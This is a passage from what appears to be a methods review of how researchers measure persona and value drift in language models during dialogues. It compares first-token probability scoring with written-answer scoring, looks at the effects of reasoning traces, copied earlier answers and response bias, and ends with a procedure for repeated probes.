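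The explanations came from greedy decoding, so each figure in the last column describes the spread after a single trace. Like the 0.08 in the invented example, it leaves out variation between traces. The experiment shows that ratings look much more certain after one explanation, but it can't show that a model's answers vary less over repeated runs.

Scores may even vary more when the model reasons first. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) collected over two million responses to personality questionnaires from 25 open models and varied, among other things, whether the models reasoned. According to Papernotes' *PERSIST*, a summary of the study, reasoning made the scores more variable while lowering perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the tokens in a text. The invented example shows the same pattern of more confidence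 within each reply and less agreement between replies. But the study also changed the order of the questions, so the reasoning traces may not be the only source of the variability.

Training may matter as much as reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of people would apply a label, such as hate speech, to a text. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training rewards answers that a program can check, with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On texts where people disagreed strongly, the R1 models came closer to the human split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But step-by-step reasoning improved the chat models' estimates in 70% of comparisons.

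Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer makes it harder for a model to represent several defensible ones. In 85% of the conflicting predictions they read closely, the R1-type model assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. The models were predicting other people's disagreement rather than reporting on themselves, and they stated their estimates in words. Still, the result is a reason not to equate prompted reasoning in a chat model with the trace of a model trained to reason.

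### Reasoning also moves the average answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that reasoning changes the average score as well as the spread, so averaging over many traces would not bring back the direct score. They took 242 items from the World Values Survey, which covers beliefs and attitudes, and placed each in 625 situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank. Across the whole study, they tested 106 models. They converted the answers into scores for the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, a standard account of human values that includes power, achievement, hedonism and security.

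To measure the effect of reasoning, one study compared direct answers with answers to prompts that added "Let's think step by step". The average score changed on all ten values. Hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, the two largest gains, while power fell by 0.014. If the 0 to 1 score covers the whole response scale, the hedonism gain equals about 0.22 points on a five-point item. The study shows individual shifts for four models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek V3, Llama 2 13B Chat and Qwen3 8B Base, none of which writes a reasoning trace by default.

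Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning favours conservation (values such as security and tradition) and self-enhancement (such as power and achievement). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that answers changed. Power fell, even though it is a self-enhancement value. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each survey item measures, and all five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems the more obvious choice. The researchers also report that reasoning moved instruction-tuned models towards the human average, but they measured this on a two-dimensional map, which can distort the distances and angles between ten-dimensional profiles.

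The size of the shift may not carry over to other questions either. The first analysis suggested that reasoning could meaningfully shift Llama 3.2 3B's universalism and security scores. On a second dataset, it shifted them by only 0.048 and 0.024, below the researchers' threshold.

Reasoning also made the answers less sensitive overall to the described situations, with the study's index falling 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39. (The paper reports a drop of 8%, which doesn't match its own figures.) Responses to economic pressure, social norms and rank weakened by 10% to 14%, while responses to risk grew by 13%. A dialogue may also shift a model's answers, so probes with and without reasoning could record different amounts of drift from the same conversation.

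### A considered report or a different measurement?

One view is that the reasoned answer is the model's considered report and should replace the direct one. People usually think about a questionnaire item before they mark it. A model that reasons before it replies to users should answer items the same way, because those users never see it answer directly. This extends the argument for scoring generated text to the reasoning that produces the text.

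Some evidence from rating tasks supports this view. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), models compared answers to questions either directly or after writing a detailed explanation. Removing the explanation made their judgements less consistent on easy comparisons, even for many strong models. On hard comparisons, consistency fell by 52% for Qwen3 30B, but it held steady or improved slightly for a few of the best models, such as DeepSeek V3. If consistency is a sign of considered judgement, reasoning helped most models but helped the strongest least.

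But consistency doesn't show that a judgement is right. Wang, Zhang and Choi could compare ratings with human preferences, and found that direct ratings were more accurate than ratings given after reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons when they used the expected score. For Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Reasoning did help smaller models choose between two replies without scoring them. The accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for such judgements, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it had to choose directly. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt for each task and didn't average over traces. Averaging might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

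The rival view is that direct and reasoned answers are separate measurements of the same model, and neither is a cleaner version of the other. The shifts Zhang and colleagues found fit this view better, because a process that only clarified the model's existing answer would not be expected to change its average values and its sensitivity to context. In the experiments by Ahnert and colleagues, reasoning also did not reliably bring simulated answers closer to people's.

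The second view is safer for comparisons. A researcher who takes it can still prefer the reasoned answer for a model that people use with reasoning switched on, because that is the condition of interest. Calling the answer "considered" makes the further claim that the model describes itself better after reasoning. To test that claim, a researcher would need to compare how well direct and reasoned self-ratings predict an outside standard, such as the human ratings of behaviour that Contreras collected.

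### Comparing models and turns

A researcher who holds the considered-report view might compare one model's reasoned score with another's direct score, treating each as the best available account of its model. If the two scores measure different things, this comparison mixes differences in traits with the effect of reasoning, and even a single model scored both ways would appear to differ from itself. It is safer to test both models with and without reasoning where possible. If one model always reasons, its scores describe the model together with its reasoning, and the researcher should state this when reporting the comparison.

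When the same error occurs between turns, it looks like drift. Suppose the model in the invented example would choose 4 with probability 0.90 and 2 with probability 0.10 when it answers directly. Its direct score is 3.80 and its reasoned score is 3.19. A study that scores the first probe directly and a later one after reasoning would report a fall of 0.61 points, even though the model had not changed. This can happen without the researcher choosing to switch methods, if a model reasons only when a prompt seems to require it and the dialogue changes how often it reasons.

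Even with reasoning on throughout, one trace per turn is too few to compare scores between turns. In the example, two independent traces favour different options 48% of the time, and when they do, the score appears to change by 1.92 points. With 30 traces per turn, the standard error of the difference between two turns is still 0.24, so a real shift of a quarter of a point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

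## What questionnaires given inside dialogues have found

Studies that question a model during a dialogue differ in how they score its answers and in whether they leave earlier answers in the conversation. The second choice matters as much as the first because the model can copy its earlier answers. Its score could then stay the same through a long dialogue even if the trait being measured had changed.

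### Steady self-reports and fading behaviour

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.1, GPT OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. In most dialogues, the model played an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, described in one of three wordings. In a default condition, the model received no description. The model first described a typical workday, then a conversation partner instructed to stay neutral kept it talking with short, open questions.

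Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran 1,370 dialogues of 18 turns each. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated itself on the 12-item ADHD Index of a standard clinical questionnaire, which gives a total from 0 to 36. The researchers parsed its answers from JSON, so this was text scoring. Three language models also rated the model's persona from the dialogue so far, using the questionnaire's observer version and without seeing the persona description. The researchers don't report whether the model's answers from turn 6 were still in the conversation at turn 12.

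| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 12 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Default | 14.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 |

When the model had a persona, its average self-report changed by at most 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18. Over the same turns, observer ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-intensity personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones, a decline that a researcher with only the self-reports would have missed.

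The self-reports may have held steady because the model could still answer from the persona description, whereas the observers had to infer the persona from behaviour. The wording of the description also mattered far more than the length of the dialogue. At turn 6, the moderate persona averaged 12.5 when the description used ratings such as "3/7" and 19.5 when it used words like "sometimes". By turn 18, neither average had moved by more than 0.3 points.

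Scores were less steady in the default condition, which is closer to a chat model answering about itself. The average rose by only 0.4 points, but larger changes in individual models partly cancelled out. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 12.4 to 15.6, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 16.3 to 13.8. With about 20 dialogues per model, these changes are roughly 2.4 and 3.2 times their standard errors, if we treat the two turns as independent samples. Some other averages are based on incomplete data. For Grok 4.1, only 8 of 14 dialogues produced a self-report at turn 6, so its averages at turns 6 and 18 partly describe different dialogues.

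Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise several possible causes, besides a fading persona, for the fall in observer ratings. The conversation may have moved away from subjects that bring out symptoms, the neutral partner gave the model little reason to display them, and raters may judge a long transcript differently from a short one. The raters also agreed less as the dialogues grew longer: reliability, where 1 is perfect, fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18. Five psychologists' ratings closely matched those of the models, but the psychologists rated 20 separate narratives, not dialogues.

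The models also differed a good deal. For the high-intensity personas, observer ratings fell by 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 5.5 for GPT 5.1.

### Scores that rose during the dialogue

Much of the same team later found self-reports that did change. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) based five personas on published case reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 and GPT OSS 120B each played all five patients, answering nine scripted questions. The questions covered three topics in random order: a Friday night with leftover pizza and cake, a lunch with colleagues, and the past week's eating.

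The model completed the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6, and two other questionnaires after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. It again returned JSON. The questionnaires were part of the same conversation as the dialogue, so the model may have been able to copy its earlier answers.

For personas with the full case description, scores rose significantly between the third and ninth exchanges by 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for GPT 5.4, 0.21 for Claude and 0.22 for Gemini. The score of the fifth model, GPT OSS, fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

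The changes are small. DeepSeek's rise is no larger than the average gap between first-round scores and those from a separate experiment, in which models completed the questionnaire after a single narrative. Even Gemini's rise is less than 4% of the scale, though this is several times the 0.6% change for the ADHD personas.

Most of the rise came from items about restricting food, on which Gemini's score rose by 0.74 points. Its score for concern about body shape rose by only 0.03, but that score was already 5.91 out of 6 and had almost no room to rise, so its steadiness is not evidence of a stable persona. One plausible reason for the higher food-restriction score is that the script asked about the patient's urges and rules around food, and the model had written several answers about them by the ninth exchange.

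The increases also moved the personas' scores further from those of the patients they were based on. In the single-narrative experiment, the models' scores already averaged 0.7 to 1.8 points above the patients' published scores.

Observers in this study rated each block of three exchanges separately, so they never compared a short transcript with a long one. Their ratings of GPT 5.4's personas still fell over the dialogue, but their ratings of Gemini's and DeepSeek's rose along with the self-reports, so behaviour does not fade in every model. However, the observers agreed with one another much less than those in the ADHD study did, which makes small changes in their average rating hard to interpret.

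In a control experiment, four models wrote about the same food situations without a persona and then completed the questionnaire. Their average scores varied widely, from 0.17 for GPT 5.4 to 5.45 for Gemini. When the researchers told the models to play a healthy 25-year-old woman, all four averaged between 0.00 and 0.27.

Haase and colleagues think the food-themed task led models without a persona to report eating problems, although the researchers did not compare it with a task on another subject. If they are right, the text before a questionnaire can strongly affect the answers of a model without a persona. Self-reports that are stable under a detailed persona may not be stable without one, as the results for ADHD items in the default condition also suggest.

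### What earlier answers do to later ones

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of earlier answers. The dialogue was a questionnaire of 120 personality statements, each with five answer options. In one condition, the model saw each item on its own. In the other, the conversation included all the earlier items and the model's answers to them. The prompts asked for an option letter, which the researchers converted to a score. The seven models in the main experiment all date from before 2025, so their individual figures are now mainly of historical interest.

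To test consistency, the researchers changed one feature of the prompt at a time and gave the questionnaire in three versions. The table gives the share of items that received the same score in all three runs for two of the changes, reordering the options and rewording the instruction.

| Model | Option order, items alone | Option order, with history | Instruction, items alone | Instruction, with history |
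|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.67% | 59.17% | 25.83% | 20.83% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 45.00% | 90.83% | 52.50% | 32.50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.67% | 40.83% | 45.83% | 65.83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.17% | 43.33% | 25.83% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.33% | 25.83% | 39.17% | 16.67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.50% | 35.83% | 13.33% | 76.67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.17% | 66.67% | 43.33% | 43.33% |

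With the history in place, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer in every option order on 71 items (59.17%), up from 14 (11.67%). Every other model's answers also became more consistent across option orders. When the instruction was reworded, the history raised agreement for three models, lowered it for three and left it unchanged for one.

The history also changed the trait scores. The two GPT models' profiles shifted most between the conditions, so researchers can report different personalities for the same model depending on whether they ask the items separately or in sequence.

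In an additional test, retaining earlier answers made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, less consistent, and its full agreement fell from 64.17% to 14.17%. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that, in its reasoning, the model sometimes tried to match its earlier answers and sometimes looked for a pattern the user might expect. If so, retaining answers would add to the differences between reasoning traces.

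### A steadier trait or copying?

Sandhan and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. To test this, they showed GPT-3.5-Turbo only its most recent answers. As they increased the number of answers shown, its scores approached those it gave with the full history. But the pattern could have been a personality or just a habit of answering "B".

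The option-order test can't distinguish between these. The researchers changed the order of the options but kept each letter's meaning, so "B" stood for "agree" in every version. A model that answered "B" to all 120 items in all three runs would reach 100% agreement even if the statements had no effect on its answers.

In a better test, the researchers gave each model a false history by replacing all of its earlier answers with "C", the neutral option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. A model that answered purely from a stable trait would have continued as before, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to "C" completely, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items.

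Sandhan and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Llama answered purely from the dialogue history, while the GPT models also drew on a personality of their own. The evidence for copying is strong, since even the GPT models chose "C" at least ten times as often as before. The evidence for a personality is weaker, because the answers that didn't follow the long run of identical ones could reflect either a trait or a general response bias.

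Opposite items provide another check for copying. A model that agrees with "You distrust people" should disagree with "You trust what people say", but a model that copies would give both the same answer. The researchers found that models were consistent on 38 pairs of similar items and struggled with 73 opposite pairs. Copying would produce this result, but so would a tendency to agree with everything.

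Copying could also explain why the history always brought runs closer together when the options were reordered, but sometimes moved them apart when the instructions were reworded. If a new instruction changes the first few answers, later answers follow the changed ones and the runs move apart. A steadier trait should have brought the runs closer together in both tests.

The best evidence for a steadier trait comes from role-play. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. Keeping the earlier answers in the dialogue lowered the average error against the human ratings from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21. Merely repeating a letter probably wouldn't bring a character's scores closer to the human ratings. Still, the improvement was small, while the share of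 items with full agreement rose from about 35% to about 50%.

Copying therefore probably accounts for much of the added consistency, particularly in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. It is likely to be a worse problem in studies of drift, because a repeated questionnaire can leave the model's earlier answer to the same item in the context, whereas the history in this experiment held answers to other items. Retained answers also give the model examples of how to reply, so they can cause a format shift.

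### Values after simulated conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) asked every item separately after the same conversation, so the model's earlier answers were not in its context. They tested 21 models, all from before 2025, mostly in the role of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people. A short instruction such as "You are Gandalf" set the role. A second copy of the model then played a user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the model answered the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

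The researchers used first-token scoring with prefilling. They began the model's reply with "Answer: (" and took the most probable of the letters A to F as its answer. They randomized the order of the options. They did not score written replies to the same items. None of the other dialogue studies described here used token probabilities.

The researchers mainly measured whether the characters kept their order on each value. If Gandalf scores above Gollum on benevolence after a conversation about grammar, he should also score above him after one about chess. They ranked all the characters after each topic and correlated the rankings, so a correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The most stable model with Tolkien's characters was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 0.43. In a separate experiment with longer conversations, its correlation fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15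 after 43, with almost no further decline after message 35.

A scoring problem could in principle produce the same decline. If longer conversations made the model choose answers more by their letter than by their content, this would add noise to the scores and scramble the rankings, because the options are in random order.

Two other results count against this explanation. Noise would also have disturbed the order of the ten values within each character, but that order stayed as similar across topics in long conversations as in short ones. The characters' profiles also moved towards the one Mixtral gives without any role. So the characters probably did become more alike, at least in the answers that the token probabilities favoured. Mixtral's written answers might have changed by a different amount.

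This decline contrasts with the steady self-reports of the ADHD personas, but the two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell what difference the scoring method made. The ADHD persona descriptions included many of the symptoms that an ADHD questionnaire covers, whereas "You are Gandalf" includes nothing about how much Gandalf values tradition. The newer study also used later models, a different measure of stability and written answers.

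### Measures without answer options

Some researchers avoid answer options. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, asked models 25 open questions about themselves, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", at different points in long coding sessions. For each question, they copied the conversation up to that point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so that no question could influence a later one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

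In a session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The difference often appeared by the first measurement rather than growing over the session. Other coding sessions had a similar effect, so it was not caused by this session's particular history.

In a typical change, the model went from disclaiming any preference to naming Python. On a questionnaire, the same change could turn a refusal into an answer and raise the option mass. Whether that counts as drift or as a format shift depends on the definition. Ding and colleagues count a change in how the model replies as drift, but they don't claim that an underlying persona has changed.

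The researchers also told the models to output a single command with no preamble. After a real coding session, some models broke this rule more often and wrote much longer replies. This is direct evidence that a long conversation can change how a model begins its answer.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that separates the default assistant from other characters the model can play. It then tracked the model's position along this direction during conversations. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature tended to move the model away from the assistant end. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the model's position doesn't reveal which option it would choose on a questionnaire item.

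### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have scored the same in-dialogue probes using both first-token probabilities and written replies. Each study that used probes used only one of the two methods.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Earlier probe answers in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Written answers in JSON | Not reported |
| Haase and colleagues | Written answers in JSON | Possibly |
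| Sandhan and colleagues | Option letters | Kept in one condition, absent in the other |
| Kovač and colleagues | Most probable letter after a prefilled opening | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Open replies, rated by a model | No |

The near-perfect agreement that Contreras found came from fresh conversations, so it can't rule out a disagreement that appears only after many turns.

The comparison would not be hard. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran their open-weight models on local machines, where a researcher can read the token probabilities as well as the reply. Kovač and colleagues could have recorded the most probable letter for each item and then let the model write an answer. But a strict JSON format would almost guarantee that the two scores agree, so the model must be free to change how it begins its reply.

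The evidence that a format shift could be mistaken for drift is therefore indirect. Nobody has yet shown a first-token score changing during a dialogue while the written answers to the same items did not.

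## Which score to trust when answers change during a dialogue

The dialogue studies described so far each used one kind of score. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used both, scoring the same answers from the first-token probabilities and from the generated text in 800 ten-turn conversations. But it compared the spread of the scores, not how they changed from turn to turn, so the choice between them still depends mostly on reasoning about how each one works.

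The three cases below use invented numbers. Researchers have measured parts of each case, but no published study appears to have documented a complete one.

### The model begins to answer in sentences

Suppose a researcher gives a model the same five-point item early and late in a dialogue. Early on, the model replies with just a digit almost every time. Later, it usually starts with words, as in "I'd say 2".

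| | Early probe | Late probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "2" | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "3" | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "4" | 0 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "5" | 0 | 0.01 |
| Option mass | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Expected score | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Usual written answer | 2 | 2 |

The expected score rises from 2 to 2.9, but 2.9 is the average for only the one reply in ten that would open with a digit. If all the other replies give 2, the average over many sampled replies is 0.10 × 2.9 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.09, so the answers have moved by less than a tenth of a point. The first-token change is therefore a format shift and not evidence of drift, and the researcher should use the written answers.

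The option mass, m, also limits how far apart the two scores can be. In the earlier formula for the long-run text score, m·E + (1 − m)·W, the average answer W in replies that open with words must lie between 1 and 5. For the early probe, the text score must then be between 1.95 and 2.15, whatever W is. For the late probe, it could be anywhere from 1.19 to 4.79, so the researcher can learn almost nothing about the answers from the first-token score.

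Researchers can use this limit to choose a minimum option mass. On a five-point scale, the scores can differ by at most 4(1 − m) points, so an option mass m of 0.975 or more keeps the difference within 0.1 points. If the errors at two turns are in opposite directions, the measured change could be wrong by up to 0.2 points.

Ding and colleagues measured something close to this format shift with their single-command test. The four Claude models were the main ones to break the no-preamble rule, and most others kept following it. Several of the other models still wrote replies at least ten times as long as their replies after filler text. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly. Because the task was to write a command rather than answer a questionnaire, the results don't show how far the option mass would have fallen.

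Martorell and Bianchi measured the option mass directly and found almost no format shift. They tested eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9 and to output only the number. Across 32,000 answers, the ten digits together received 99.9% of the probability on average and never less than 72%. Asking for a bare number right before the answer seems to prevent format shift, at least in ten-turn conversations with short replies.

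### The probabilities move but the top answer stays the same

Suppose the model always replies with a bare digit, so the option mass is 1 throughout. Early in the dialogue, "2" has a probability of 0.80 and "3" has 0.20. Later, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The greedy answer is 2 both times, but the expected score rises from 2.20 to 2.45.

The expected score should change here, because a user who received replies sampled at temperature 1 would see the answer 3 in 45% of them instead of 20%. A researcher who recorded only one greedy reply per turn would report no change.

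Sampling can reveal the change, but it takes many replies. The standard deviation of the answers is 0.40 early on and 0.50 later. With 30 replies per turn, the standard error of the difference is 0.117, so the rise of 0.25 is about 2.1 standard errors. With 10 replies per turn, the rise is about 1.2 standard errors. A researcher who requires a change of at least two standard errors will detect this one in about 56% of attempts with 30 replies per turn and about 22% with 10. Detecting it in 80% of attempts takes just over 50 replies per turn.

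Martorell and Bianchi also found that greedy answers cluster on a few values. They compared the expected digit, the greedy digit and one digit sampled at temperature 0.8 for the same answers. Depending on the state rated, the entropy was 0.53 to 1.06 bits for the greedy digits, 0.85 to 1.54 bits for the expected digits and 0.87 to 1.69 bits for the sampled digits.

They also estimated each state from the model's activations. For happiness, they found a direction that separates happy replies from sad ones and measured where the activations lay along it. The table shows how strongly each kind of rating correlated with this internal score, averaged over the eight models.

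| State rated | Expected digit | Greedy digit | One sampled digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Interest | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Focus | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Impulsivity | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The expected digit did best for all four states, though its lead was small for impulsivity. However, a single sampled digit is a weak baseline, because the average of many digits sampled at temperature 1 would approach the expected digit. Martorell and Bianchi also measured the internal score at the position where the model produces its rating, so the score may partly represent the rating itself.

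Over the ten turns, the expected ratings rose in all four states, by an average of 0.30 to 0.86 points. These averages are smaller than one step of the scale, so a single greedy answer could easily miss the change, although the researchers did not test this.

Even a real rise in the ratings does not necessarily mean that the state itself has risen. When Martorell and Bianchi measured the internal scores during the model's ordinary replies, before asking for a rating, the scores for happiness, interest and focus fell over the dialogue while the ratings rose. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. Asking for a rating also changed the internal scores, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after the user's ordinary next message. Asking about the length of the previous reply changed them just as much. Scoring the text instead of the probabilities would not avoid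 this problem, because both scores come after the question.

### The model agrees more with everything

In the third case, the answers really change, and both first-token and text scoring detect it. The researcher can still be wrong to call the change drift, because the model may only have become more inclined to agree with any statement. If so, and the researcher averages its answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, without reversing either, both averages will rise.

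| | Early probes | Late probes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of forward-keyed items | 3.8 | 4.2 | +0.4 |
| Mean of reverse-keyed items | 2.4 | 2.8 | +0.4 |
| Response bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Trait estimate | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

If F is the forward-keyed mean, R is the reverse-keyed mean and 3 is the middle of the scale, then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, which increases the difference between them, while a stronger tendency to agree raises both and leaves the difference unchanged. In the example, response bias accounts for the whole change.

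The usual trait score, which reverses the reverse-keyed answers and averages all the items, removes this bias only if half the items are reverse-keyed. If the share of reverse-keyed items is q, a change in bias of Δb moves the trait score by (1 − 2q)·Δb. With 20% reverse-keyed items, the score in the example would rise by 0.24 points, and with none it would rise by 0.4. The half-difference of F and R avoids this error whatever the proportion, but it is less precise when few items are reverse-keyed.

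### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used these formulas to find out why models get different personality scores. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, and compared them with 20,993 people who had completed the same 300-item personality questionnaire. They describe respondent i's answer to item j as

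x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and b is the respondent's bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is random error. Averaging over items removes most of the error, so the forward-keyed mean is approximately θ + b and the reverse-keyed mean is approximately 2m − θ + b. Solving these two equations for θ and b gives the formulas above.

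The equations also show whether respondents differ more in the trait or in bias. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward-keyed means will have low reverse-keyed means, so the two will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in the models.

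When random error is small, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is this correlation. Response bias therefore accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, the correlations fell to between +.55 and +.74, which still puts the share due to bias at about 78% to 87%.

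More capable models were only modestly less biased. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were slightly less biased, but the difference was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but there were only ten of them. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain the bias.

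Meyer and colleagues then added 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking, for a total of 29 measures. The more reverse-keyed items a measure had, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people. The models looked highly consistent on measures with almost no reverse-keyed items, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced measures.

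This pattern held whether the open models generated a constrained answer or the researchers took the answer from token probabilities. Across ten combinations of scoring method, option order and other prompt settings, the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Greedy constrained decoding picks its answer from the same probabilities, so this was not an independent test of free text. It does show that changing the scoring method does not remove response bias.

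These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that response bias causes 81% to 90% of drift. Even a large bias cancels out when turns are compared, if it stays constant. But a strong bias can hide drift if it pushes answers to the end of the scale, and a model that gives every item the same number can't show a change in trait. Meyer and colleagues asked each item in a fresh conversation in their main test and did not measure how bias changes during a dialogue.

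Researchers could apply the same reasoning to changes between turns. If the trait changes by Δθ and the bias by Δb, the forward-keyed mean changes by Δb + Δθ and the reverse-keyed mean by Δb − Δθ. Across many dialogues, these two changes will correlate positively if bias shifts vary more than trait shifts, and negatively if they vary less. The correlation would show how much of the apparent drift comes from response bias.

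### What each side recommends

Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricted formats over token probabilities, based on work in which models predicted people's answers. Wang and colleagues advise inspecting the written text, which protects against the format shift in the first case, but a single greedy answer would miss the movement in the second.

Martorell and Bianchi do not recommend either score as a measure of a model's internal state. But their results support using the expected value to read a numerical rating, because it keeps the spread of sampled answers and follows the internal score more closely. This works well when nearly all the probability is on the digits, as it was in their study.

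Studies of drift should use the written answers to determine whether the model's answers have changed, because written answers remain meaningful when the model stops starting its replies with an option. When the option mass is high at both turns, the expected score is the better estimate of the size of the change. Neither score can separate a trait from response bias without reverse-keyed items.

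### A procedure for repeated probes

Researchers should ask each item on a separate copy of the dialogue, as both Ding and colleagues and Martorell and Bianchi did, to avoid the effects that Sandhan and colleagues found when earlier answers were kept in the dialogue. A question can still affect its own answer, so its wording should stay the same at every turn.

The answer format should also stay the same, including the labels, the reasoning setting and any opening words the researcher supplies. The instruction to give only a number should go in the probe, so that it is close to the answer. Constrained decoding should be a last resort, and anyone who uses it needs to know how much total probability the model gave the answer options before the other tokens were blocked.

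Format instructions may also suppress the drift a researcher wants to measure. When Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated the required format, its answers returned almost completely to the usual assistant style. Repeating the instructions had the same effect. A probe's instruction should therefore be brief and should not mention the model's identity. A few open questions, asked on separate copies of the dialogue, can reveal changes that the strict format suppresses.

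At every probe, the researcher should record the option mass and both scores. Kreutner and colleagues describe software that supports scoring by token probabilities, restricted answers and open text. The text score needs several sampled replies. If the model reasons before answering, both scores need many reasoning traces.

The options should appear in more than one order, with the same set of orders at every turn. Otherwise a preference for one label could look like a change in the answer between turns. For a rating scale, presenting each item in both directions is enough. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not remove the response bias they measured. They suggest that reversing it for only half the items might separate the bias from the trait, but they have not tested this.

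A study should reverse-key about half its items and report the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means separately. If the model's tendency to agree changes during the dialogue, this matters more than the choice between first-token and text scoring.

A comparison dialogue of equal length shows how much the scores change without the influence under study. If an emotional conversation raises a trait score by 0.25 points and a neutral one raises it by 0.15, only 0.10 points can be attributed to the emotional content. The comparison also adds error. With 30 replies per probe and answers that vary as much as in the second case, the standard error rises from 0.117 to about 0.165. Even if the neutral conversation left the score unchanged, the 0.25-point difference would be only 1.5 standard errors.

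The choice of neutral control depends on the claim. Ding and colleagues used meaningless filler, which controls only for length. Unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real one did, so a researcher who wants to show that a particular topic caused the drift needs an ordinary conversation on another topic as well as filler.

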